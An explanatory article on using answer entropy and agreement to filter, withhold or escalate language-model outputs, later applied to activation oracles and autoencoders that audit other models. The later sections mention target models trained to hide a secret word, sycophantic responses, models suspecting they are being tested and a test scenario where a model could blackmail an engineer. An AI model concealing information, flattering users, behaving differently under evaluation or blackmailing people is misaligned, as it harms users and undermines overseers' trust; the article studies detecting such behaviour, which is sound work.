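Extra tokens in an answer can lower the minimum and raise the maximum, just as extra questions can for an item. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer or shorter than sound ones, both measures will therefore partly reflect length.

The problem with predictable tokens applies only partly to questions. A model must include such tokens to write grammatically, but the person or software writing the questions can leave out trivial ones. The poor result for the minimum in *CrossHallu* is therefore more a reason to choose questions carefully than evidence against taking the minimum.

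Sampling noise, by contrast, puts the minimum over questions at a disadvantage. The software can calculate a token's entropy exactly from the model's probabilities, but it estimates a question's entropy from sampled answers, which can give an accidental zero when five samples happen to agree. The minimum over tokens was weak even without accidental zeros. They can also distort the minimum over questions, unless the filter retests the question with the lowest entropy.

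Tokens in one answer also depend on each other. Once a model has written an invented birth year, it can calculate the person's age at death from that year with little uncertainty. The error then produces one token with high entropy and many with low entropy, which lower the mean but leave the maximum unchanged. If the model instead answers questions about the birth year and the age in separate runs, it has to invent the year each time, so its answers to both questions vary. The missing knowledge therefore raises the entropy of two questions in the average over questions, but of only one token in the average over tokens.

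## From a ranking to a decision to withhold

Ranking outputs by entropy puts the most suspect ones first, but it doesn't determine how many are too suspect to use. Whether a system needs such a cutoff depends on what it does with the outputs.

If a person checks the outputs in order, the ranking is enough. An editor with time for 50 checks takes the 50 claims with the highest entropy, whether those entropies are near 0.4 or 1.4 nats. A system that withholds answers, or escalates doubtful questions to a person or a stronger, more expensive model, needs a threshold because it has to decide about each answer as it arrives. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, suggest both blocking doubtful answers and sending them to human reviewers. They note that the right threshold depends on the score, the questions and how harmful missed errors are relative to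 false alarms.

A filter determines which of the model's answers a user sees, but does not change the answers themselves. It can therefore raise the share of shown answers that are right, but not the number of right answers. Escalation can raise both, because a person or another system supplies a new answer.

### What a filter does to 1,000 answers

A filter's effect depends on three rates. The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong before filtering. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the filter withholds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it withholds.

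Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) provide realistic values in *When Models Hesitate*. Their signal, which they call answer instability, is the entropy of the final answers that a program extracts from the samples. The researchers gave 130 prompts to each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifty prompts were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, 50 were multiple-choice questions, and 30 asked for output that follows a rule, such as a list with exactly three items. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers graded the most common answer.

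| Five samples | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 381 | 40 |
| Not all agree | 38 | 61 |

Suppose a filter withholds every answer on which the five samples disagree. The base rate is 19.4% (101 of 520), the hit rate is 60.4% (61 of 101), and the false-alarm rate is 9.1% (38 of 419). For 1,000 answers, these rates give the following result.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
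| All answers, before filtering | 806 | 194 | 80.6% |
| Answers shown | 733 | 77 | 90.5% |
| Answers withheld | 73 | 117 | 38.4% |

The filter cuts the number of wrong answers shown from 194 to 77, and it also hides 73 right answers. Coverage is 81%. In general, with base rate e, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

precision = (1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)]

Whether the filter is worth using depends on the base rate. The next table keeps the hit and false-alarm rates fixed, although in practice changing the model or subject would probably change them too.

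| Wrong before filtering | Wrong answers shown | Right answers lost | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 86 | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| 194 in 1,000 | 77 | 73 | 80.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 in 1,000 | 198 | 45 | 50.0% | 69.7% |

With an accurate model, the filter withholds almost three right answers for every wrong one. With a model that is wrong half the time, the filter withholds almost seven wrong answers for every right one, but 30% of the answers it shows are still wrong.

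The model's answers varied between samples for the 61 errors that this filter would withhold, so these errors fit the definition of confabulations. Arana and colleagues therefore measured a fall in the number of confabulated answers that reach a user, as well as better separation of right answers from wrong ones. For each of the other 40 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer five times. Most of these are probably stable mistakes, although a few may be confabulations that matched by chance.

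The 60% hit rate is probably too high for ordinary questions. On the 30 prompts with a rule, a program recorded only whether each output followed the rule, and entropy measured how much these pass-or-fail results varied. A system with such a program could reject the failing outputs without using entropy. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, but 0.680 on the mathematics problems and 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions. The prompts with a rule also produced 30 of the 101 errors. If the filter caught all 30, it caught only 31 of the other 71, a hit rate of 44%.

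### Choosing a threshold from graded answers

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests models over a range of cut-offs, including strict ones, because a result at a single cut-off can hide how a score behaves at the others. Someone setting up a filter can make the same comparison on their own questions:

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, and grade the model's answers.
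2. Compute each question's entropy with the same model, prompt, temperature and number of samples that the system will use.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the coverage and the error rate of the answers that pass.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the best trade-off, and test it on graded answers that played no part in the choice.

The best trade-off depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. Let b be the benefit of showing a right answer and c the harm of showing a wrong one, both compared with showing nothing. Showing an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is below b / (b + c). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 10%. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, unanimous answers were wrong 9.5% of the time, just below that limit, while the others were wrong 61.6% of the time.

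Using a standard measure of accuracy to choose the threshold may give a very different result. Bouchard and Chauhan used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of right answers that pass. They chose each threshold on four fifths of the graded answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. In one test, Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old Google model, answered only 28% of a set of real Google searches correctly. With semantic entropy as the score, the chosen thresholds gave an average precision of 51% and let through 64% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter would show about 179 right ones and 172 wrong ones. A precision of 51% is much better than 28%, but it would be unacceptable wherever a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one.

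The graded set also has to be large enough. If 100 graded answers pass a threshold and three of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 7.6%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this bound instead of the observed rate and picks the largest threshold at which the bound meets the target. Meeting a strict target requires grading many answers. Even if no accepted answer is wrong, the upper bound falls below 5% only when there are at least 59 of them.

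Trying many thresholds on the same graded answers brings back the winner's curse, because the lowest error rate may be due to chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen from data as a statistical problem separate from the quality of the score, and a better entropy estimate does not solve it.

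The target can be ambiguous. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system releases a wrong answer to a question from the error rate among the answers it releases. In the 1,000-answer example, the first is 7.7% and the second is 9.5%. They differ much more when a filter is strict. If a filter releases 100 of 1,000 answers and 40 of those are wrong, it releases a wrong answer to 4% of questions, but 40% of the answers users see are wrong.

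### Why a threshold does not carry over

Entropy rises with temperature for both right and wrong answers. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations that looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, so a threshold chosen at 1 would let more of them through at 0.5. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the temperature as well, since too much variety inflates entropy and too little hides real inconsistency.

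The two versions of semantic entropy may also respond differently to a new temperature. Counted answers reflect the temperature used for sampling, but common software, including OpenAI's interface, typically reports token probabilities as they would be at temperature 1, regardless of the sampling temperature (*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, 2025).

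Entropy tends to rise with the number of samples, because more samples reveal more distinct answers. With GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured a semantic entropy of 1.22 with five samples and 2.23 with thirty. Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum, ln N for N samples, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, but different sample sizes can still need different thresholds. For example, five samples that split 4 to 1 and ten that split 8 to 2 both have an entropy of 0.50 nats. After the division, the first set scores 0.31 and the second 0.22, so a threshold of 0.25 would reject the first and accept the second.

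With few samples, most thresholds also accept the same answers. The entropy of five samples is zero if they all agree and otherwise at least just over 0.50 nats, the value for a 4–1 split, so every threshold up to 0.5 nats accepts only unanimous answers. Arana and colleagues therefore found the same coverage (81.0%) and accuracy (90.5%) at every threshold in this range, but they concluded that the filter needs no careful tuning there. At 0.6, the filter also accepts 4–1 splits, which raises coverage to 94.2% and lowers accuracy to 84.2%. More than half of the newly accepted answers were therefore wrong.

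The base of the logarithm matters when someone copies a published entropy threshold. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) tests cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3 on 15 answers per question, using base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the same cut-offs are 1.38 and 0.69. The stricter cut-off still accepts a question on which nine answers agree and the other six agree on a different answer.

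A new subject changes both the base rate of errors and the relation between entropy and error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a system that was fitted on trivia questions and then used on Google searches without refitting, and notes that the system's calibration offers no guarantee after such a change. Thresholds are much more dependable when the questions stay similar. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies models that can give up partway through their reasoning, set thresholds on one half of a test set. The share of questions refused in the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average, though a stable refusal rate does not guarantee a stable error rate.

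### Repairing unstable answers

A system can ask the model to try again instead of withholding an unstable answer. Arana and colleagues tested this by asking for step-by-step reasoning whenever the five samples disagreed. The new answer replaced the old one.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most common answer | 80.6% | not given |
| Repair only unstable answers | 92.3% | 737,865 |
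| Repair every answer | 100.0% | 951,624 |

Repairing a random selection of the same size gave only a modest gain, which suggests that instability is a useful trigger for repair. Using instability as the trigger saved 22% of the tokens compared with repairing everything.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though. An accuracy of 92.3% means 480 right answers out of 520, which is the 419 that were right at the start plus all 61 unstable errors. To reach it, repair would have to fix every one of those errors without making any right answer wrong. The perfect score from repairing every answer is just as surprising, because GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 at first answered only 60% and 64% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Arana and colleagues also note that part of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning in general, since they did not test it as the starting method for all prompts.

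### Semantic entropy against cheaper scores

Repeated sampling is worth the extra computation only if the resulting filter beats scores that need just one answer. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues made this comparison in their systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). They computed semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and compared it with a single-answer score. For two open models, that score was sequence likelihood, which is based on the answer's token probabilities. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was a confidence rating generated by the model, from "very low" to "very high".

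The table gives the AUROC and the calibration error. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A lower calibration error is better.

| Model and questions | AUROC, alternative | AUROC, semantic entropy | Calibration error, alternative | Calibration error, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
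| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.045 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Google searches | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.197 | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.621 | 0.559 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B, Google searches | 0.633 | 0.510 | 0.328 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2, trivia | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.201 | 0.328 |
| GPT-5.2, Google searches | 0.648 | 0.603 | 0.342 | 0.263 |

Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in only three of the six comparisons. Its calibration error was lower in four, but good calibration is not enough for filtering. If a model is right 40% of the time, a score that gives every answer a confidence of 40% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy came close to this for Mistral on Google searches, with a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.510.

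These AUROC figures are far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, and two choices in the review may explain part of the difference. The first is that Abbasli and colleagues converted entropy to confidence by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of distinct meanings in the sample and subtracting the result from 1. This can reverse the order of two questions. If probabilities are estimated by counting answers, ten answers split 6 and 4 between two meanings have an entropy of 0.67 nats and a confidence of 0.03. Ten answers split 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 among six meanings have a higher entropy, 1.50 nats, but also a higher confidence, 0.16. If the AUROC figures were computed from these confidences, they don't measure how well plain entropy ranks the questions.

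The second is the review's grading by BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Abbasli and colleagues themselves describe BLEU as very sensitive to length. Grading errors tend to pull the AUROC of every score towards 0.5.

The review measures separation and calibration. It also reports that, for GPT-5.2 on trivia, the area under the risk–coverage curve (roughly the average error rate over all cut-offs) fell from 0.354 to 0.203. That suggests fewer errors among accepted answers, but the review does not identify which errors were confabulations or report how many a working filter would remove.

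### Sending doubtful questions to a larger model

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested entropy as a signal for passing a problem from a small model to a larger one. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 250 GSM8K problems ten times each, and problems on which its entropy was high went to the 12-billion-parameter version. On its own, the small model was right 37.2% of the time and the large one 48.4%.

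Entropy predicted the small model's errors well (AUROC 0.871), but was less good at predicting whether escalation would turn a wrong answer into a right one (AUROC 0.734). The small model's answers scatter both on problems that only the large model can solve and on problems that neither model can solve.

Escalating 56% of the problems gave the best overall accuracy, 52.8%. Escalating the same number at random would have given 43.5%. The system also beat the large model, because it kept some right answers on problems the large model got wrong.

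By the same figures, 44% of problems stayed with the small model, which answered about 67% of them correctly. Withholding the rest would therefore give a precision of 67% at 44% coverage, compared with 52.8% at full coverage when they are escalated. About 59% of the escalated problems still ended with a wrong answer. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest adding a third option, declining questions that neither model is likely to answer correctly.

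Escalation can also cost more than it saves. Let k be the number of samples from the small model, r the share of questions escalated, and γ the cost of one answer from the large model in units of one answer from the small model. The system costs k + rγ per question, and always using the large model costs γ. Escalation is therefore cheaper only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and 56% escalated, the system would save compute only if the large model used more than about 23 times as much per answer as the small one. Judging by their parameter counts, the ratio was about 12, so the system used 39% more compute than using the large model for everything. Five samples gave almost the same AUROC (0.865) and used slightly less compute than the large model alone, with an accuracy of 52.0%. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791.

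Much of the study is about mistakes that can make a signal look better than it is, several of which the researchers had made themselves:

- Leaving the target unclear. On the same data, AUROC can differ by more than 0.2 depending on whether the signal has to predict the small model's errors or the benefit of escalation.
- Omitting a difficulty baseline. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple program that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations in each problem reached 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, so entropy was adding real information there.
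- Ignoring how much there is to gain. On the artificial problems, even a perfect system would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 percentage points.
- Leaving out the cost of sampling. Counting ten samples as one unit hides the fact that the system pays for them on every question, including those it never escalates.
- Generalizing from one set of questions. A score based on token probabilities did worse than guessing on the artificial problems but better than guessing on GSM8K.

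The study also shows that a small test proves little. In an early run with 15 problems, entropy had an AUROC of 0.929, which later runs did not reproduce. When the researchers sampled answers to the same 96 problems twice, the AUROC changed by 0.037, so they treat differences below about 0.04 as noise.

Another of their results shows the danger of using a default threshold. They tested a method that needs less computation because it looks up similar past questions instead of sampling. The method ranked questions slightly better than chance, but with the usual threshold of 0.5, its decisions about whether to escalate were right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for never escalating.

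The figure of 0.871 measures only separation. Routing did reduce the number of wrong answers, but it did so by having a larger model supply new answers, and the study did not count confabulations separately from other errors.

### Entropy as a gate on training data

Withholding can also apply to data that one model generates for another to learn from. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, had a model solve each mathematics problem several times without access to the right answer. If the answer entropy was low enough, they kept the most common answer and the shortest reasoning that led to it. This resembles Li and Qiu's filter for saved examples.

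The table compares the accepted answers with ordinary majority voting without a gate. The comparison is approximate because the voting figures come from the full test sets, which also include the tenth of the questions that the researchers set aside with known answers.

| Problems | Accepted by the gate | Accepted answers that were right | Majority vote without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 35 of 45 | 97.1% | 86% |
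| SVAMP | 81 of 90 | 96.3% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 81 of 90 | 91.4% | 89% |
| MultiArith | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the high precision was there before the gate was applied. On GSM8K, the gate probably added only two or three percentage points, and on MultiArith it had nothing to remove. He and colleagues do not report the precision of the same answers without the gate, so their results do not measure exactly how many false answers it removed.

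They also prove that the gate cannot lower average precision if the chance of the most common answer being right never rises as entropy rises. The answers below any threshold must then be right at least as often as the full set. The proof is sound but adds little, because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

The assumption can also be false. Suppose that half of a set of questions invite a common mistake, so that the samples are unanimous but only 60% of the answers are right. On the other half, the samples vary slightly and 80% of the most common answers are right. Accepting every answer gives a precision of 70%, and accepting only the unanimous ones lowers it to 60%. Anyone with graded examples can check for this by comparing accuracy at different levels of entropy. The data from Arana and colleagues pass a simple version of this test, since 90.5% of the unanimous answers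 were right, compared with 38.4% of the others.

The gate does not check reasoning, so a solution with the right answer can still contain invalid steps. He and colleagues used accepted solutions as worked examples in the prompt rather than training a model on them. The examples changed accuracy by −2, +2, +1 and 0 percentage points on the four sets, a difference of at most two questions in each. Training could amplify any remaining errors, because the wrong answers most likely to pass the gate are those the first model repeats consistently.

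## Filtering what models say about the internals of other models

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, can carry information that the model never writes. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It can confabulate like any other language model, and its answers are harder to check than most.

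### How an activation oracle answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the target model, the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's own network, software adds the target's activations at the placeholders:

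h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the target's activation, and the double bars mean length. The formula scales v to the length of h, so it uses only the direction of v.

The training set had about one million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a target's hidden instructions, some were yes-no questions about a text, and in most the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on tasks unlike these.

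In one such task, researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without naming it. They then pass the target's activations to the oracle and prompt it for the word. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the oracle's answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

### Why its confabulations are hard to catch

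In the guessing game, the researchers can grade the answer because they chose the word. An investigator looking for an unknown goal or belief has no known answer to check against. The target model's text may not mention it, and nobody can read it directly from the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues write that because they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, "it will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". In a plain-language account of the method, Anthropic also warns that an answer may reflect the oracle's understanding instead of the target's.

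Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, retrained the oracle on their own data and found that it attempted at least 99.9% of questions about short texts, although its average correctness score was only 0.42 or 0.50 out of 1, depending on the target. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, it invented the patient's name in 99% of cases but got the patient's sex right just as often, so getting one detail right is no reason to trust the others.

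Even a correct answer may not come from the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a target model logic puzzles, some complete and others missing a key fact. They then inserted the same neutral words into both kinds of run and asked the oracle about the activations at those words. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it was responding to the words rather than to the target's state. In another test, about facts that Chinese models conceal, the oracle did at least as well without activations because it had already learned the facts.

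An oracle that reconstructs the nearby text or answers from its own memory can give the same answer in every sample, so low entropy does not rule out either problem.

### Keeping the answers that ten samples share

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested a simple filter on the guessing game. They drew ten answers per item at temperature 1 and kept an item only if its consensus share was at least 0.8. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time without the filter and 94.3% of the time on the items that passed, but only 19.4% of items passed.

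The next table converts these percentages to 1,000 items. It assumes that the unfiltered figure describes the same answers that the filter judged.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 466 | 534 | 46.6% |
| Answers kept | 183 | 11 | 94.3% |
| Answers withheld | 283 | 523 | 35.1% |

The filter removes about 98% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. The five-sample filter based on Arana and colleagues' data removed only 9% of the right answers but let through 40% of the wrong ones.

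Part of the loss comes from the strict cut-off. If the oracle gives a word 80% of the time, at least eight of ten samples will agree on it in only 68% of runs. That chance falls to 17% for a word it gives 60% of the time, and to about 1% for a word it gives 40% of the time. The filter will therefore usually reject a correct word that is only the most frequent of the oracle's several answers.

An entropy threshold would keep a slightly different set of items, because a split of 8, 1, 1 passes the consensus rule but has higher entropy than a split of 7, 3, which fails it.

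Bauer and colleagues recommend the filter for any oracle that researchers use to find specific facts. The filter needs no training and no access to token probabilities. However, the 94.3% comes from a task with one short, fixed answer. Free-form descriptions of a model's reasoning would need to be grouped by meaning before the filter could be applied. Supplying activations from more token positions can also reduce errors before any filtering. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly linearly with the number of positions.

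### When the oracle always says "No"

Agreement is a poor guide to reliability when an oracle has a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen, a family of open models, often answer "No" to yes-no questions regardless of the activations. On a test of whether the target was being sycophantic (telling the user what they wanted to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing.

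The probabilities behind the answers were much more informative. When Bauer and colleagues ranked the cases by the difference between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. The oracle still scored "No" higher on sycophantic responses, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose the oracle answers "Yes" 10% of the time when a response is sycophantic and 2% of the time when it is not. A filter that requires eight matching answers out of ten would pass a false "No" for 93% of the sycophantic responses. The entropy of the oracle's answers would be 0.33 nats for sycophantic responses and 0.10 nats for the others, both low enough to pass most cut-offs. Comparing the probability of "Yes" with its usual level would separate the two groups perfectly.

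The default answer may not explain every poor result. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUROC of at most about 0.60 on their own sycophancy test. That test used a larger Qwen model but only ten prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and ten without. Bauer and colleagues also caution that results on some of their measures change with the wording of the question.

Training can also make an oracle miss a particular answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares oracles on targets that give hints about a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model named the exact word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, so the failure was in turning it into an answer. Drawing more samples from the same oracle would not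 correct this error, but querying an oracle with different training might reveal it.

### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and colleagues compared agreement with four other measures of confidence on the guessing game. They used four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and 6,000 test cases for each method and oracle. The five methods were:

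- Forced choice. The software scores each of the 20 possible secret words as an answer and scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The highest is the confidence.
- Agreement. The oracle answers 20 times, and the consensus share is the confidence.
- Answer probability. The oracle answers once, and the confidence is the probability of the tokens in its answer word.
- Confidence labels. The software calculates how likely the oracle is to describe its confidence as "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high".
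- A stated number. The oracle writes its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles. Agreement is measured at temperature 1, and the label score is the probability of "very high".

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
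| Answer probability | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
| Confidence labels | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
| A stated number | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |

When a list of candidate answers is available, forced choice is clearly best. It also changes which answers the oracles give, raising their accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. For every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were right.

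The gain from forced choice comes from excluding words that cannot be the secret. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. Instead, the oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. Such words take up probability that could have gone to the right answer. In 44 to 64% of cases, none of the 20 samples contained the secret word, so no rule for counting samples could have found it. Forced choice still found it in about a quarter of those cases.

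Forced choice cannot help an investigator who does not know which candidates to list. It always returns one of them, so if the true answer is missing, the result is wrong even when the confidence is high.

Without a list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement, mainly because its calibration error was never very high on any oracle. Agreement has little advantage over the probability of a single answer for ranking answers. It had a higher AUROC on two oracles and a lower one on the other two, and it requires twenty answers instead of one. The single-answer probability is therefore worth trying first when token probabilities are available.

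Stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones for any oracle. Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen oracle stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. In one example, it gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

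Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not their answers are right. The confidence labels support that explanation. "Very high" was the most likely label in almost every case, but its probability was usually higher when the answer was right. The oracle's probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the number it wrote.

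### When agreement matches accuracy

Agreement measures how often the oracle gives the same answer. Changing the temperature changes agreement without giving the oracle any new information, so a consensus share of 80% does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. The next table shows the calibration error of agreement at different temperatures.

| Oracle | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Best temperature tested |
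|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.334 | 0.057 | 0.057 (at 1) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.479 | 0.147 | 0.077 (at 2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.613 | 0.177 | 0.040 (at 1.75) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.453 | 0.134 | 0.117 (at 1.3) |

At temperature 0.3, the oracles repeat wrong answers far too consistently. For Gemma 2 9B, agreement exceeded accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points.

Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature using a few secret words that the auditor already knows. The auditor picks the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on those words. Five words were enough to bring the calibration error on the other words close to the lowest value in the tests.

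A change that improves a model's calibration can make its confidence a worse filter. Raising the temperature of the Qwen3.6 oracle from 1 to 2 roughly halved its calibration error, but its AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.770 and its accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2%. An auditor who checks the most confident answers first should keep the lower temperature, because only the ranking of the answers matters for that purpose.

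The number of samples affects calibration more than ranking. For Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.808 with three samples and 0.829 with twenty, while the calibration error fell from 0.240 to 0.057. Calibration is worse with three samples partly because the consensus share cannot be lower than a third, even if all three disagree. Most of the improvement came within the first ten samples.

Calibration also depends on the secret word. Qwen3 8B named "moon" in 83% of cases but "rock" in 12%. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction to ten of the words and applied it to the other ten, the calibration error of agreement rose from 0.061 to 0.094, because the correction was partly fitted to the difficulty of the first ten.

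### Many questions about one activation record

An investigator can save the activations from one run of a target model as a record and ask many questions about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes reading activations at three depths of the network and asking about each with the answer options in two orders, which gives six readings. Torrielli and colleagues did not rank whole records by average or minimum entropy, so what follows is inference.

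Suppose an oracle answers ten questions about each of two records, E and F. Two are yes-no questions that always get the default "No". Seven ask about things that neither record contains, and the answers to each split evenly among five possibilities. The tenth asks about a fact that only E contains. Its answers split nine to one when the question is about E and evenly among five possibilities when it is about F.

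| Score | Record E | Record F |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten questions | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Minimum of all ten questions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average without the yes-no questions | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| Minimum without the yes-no questions | 0.33 | 1.61 |

Minimum entropy cannot distinguish the two records when the yes-no questions are included, because the lowest-entropy answer in both is the default one. Without those questions, it separates the records far better than average entropy does. Average entropy ranks the records correctly in both cases in this example, but the difference is small enough for sampling noise to hide it.

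For an oracle, then, minimum entropy looks like the better search tool only after the investigator has removed questions with default answers. The investigator can find these questions by asking the same question about activations from unrelated text and comparing the answers, as described earlier. Bauer and colleagues included this kind of activation swap among the criteria in one of their training experiments.

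When one question is asked in several wordings, the answers should be pooled instead of taking the average or minimum entropy across wordings. Some of the wrong answers that Torrielli and colleagues collected repeated a word from the question, such as "secret". If another wording omits that word, a copied answer should change, while an answer read from the activations should stay the same.

### Explanations that repeat across tokens

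A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first model when the prediction is close to the original activation.

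This reward doesn't require the text to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. A claim about the target model's predictions could be useful without appearing in the text, so these figures don't directly measure how many claims about the target are false. Another model could still use the explanations to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86% accuracy.

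Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as the rebuilt activations improved. They suggest that an unsupported detail can still help the second model rebuild the activation, so training rewards it.

In one of their examples, a single explanation contains the kind of inconsistent answers typical of confabulation. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his name as Tracy Ellzell. It is right that the text is about a person's real name, but the names it gives are made up.

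Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with themes more reliable than specific details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. This is a weaker form of consensus than agreement between independent samples of unrelated material, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. The same misleading cue can therefore affect all of their explanations.

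Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a rule closer to the minimum for a different task, detecting whether a target model suspected it was being tested. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens of its response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. They call this choice arbitrary. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the rule would flag 39% of responses in which the target had no such suspicion. In practice, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

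The rule can also produce false negatives. In a test where the target could blackmail an engineer, the rule detected suspicion less often than the target openly expressed it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and a random sample of 50 tokens often excluded the short relevant passage.

### Repeated text and the "soul document"

Consistent output has also pointed to a real document in a case without an activation oracle. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss published on the forum LessWrong a long text that Claude Opus 4.5 had generated. It appeared to be Anthropic's guide to the model's character and values, and became known as the "soul document". Models often hallucinate text of this kind, so Weiss generated the first passage ten times. The only difference he found was a missing parenthetical remark.

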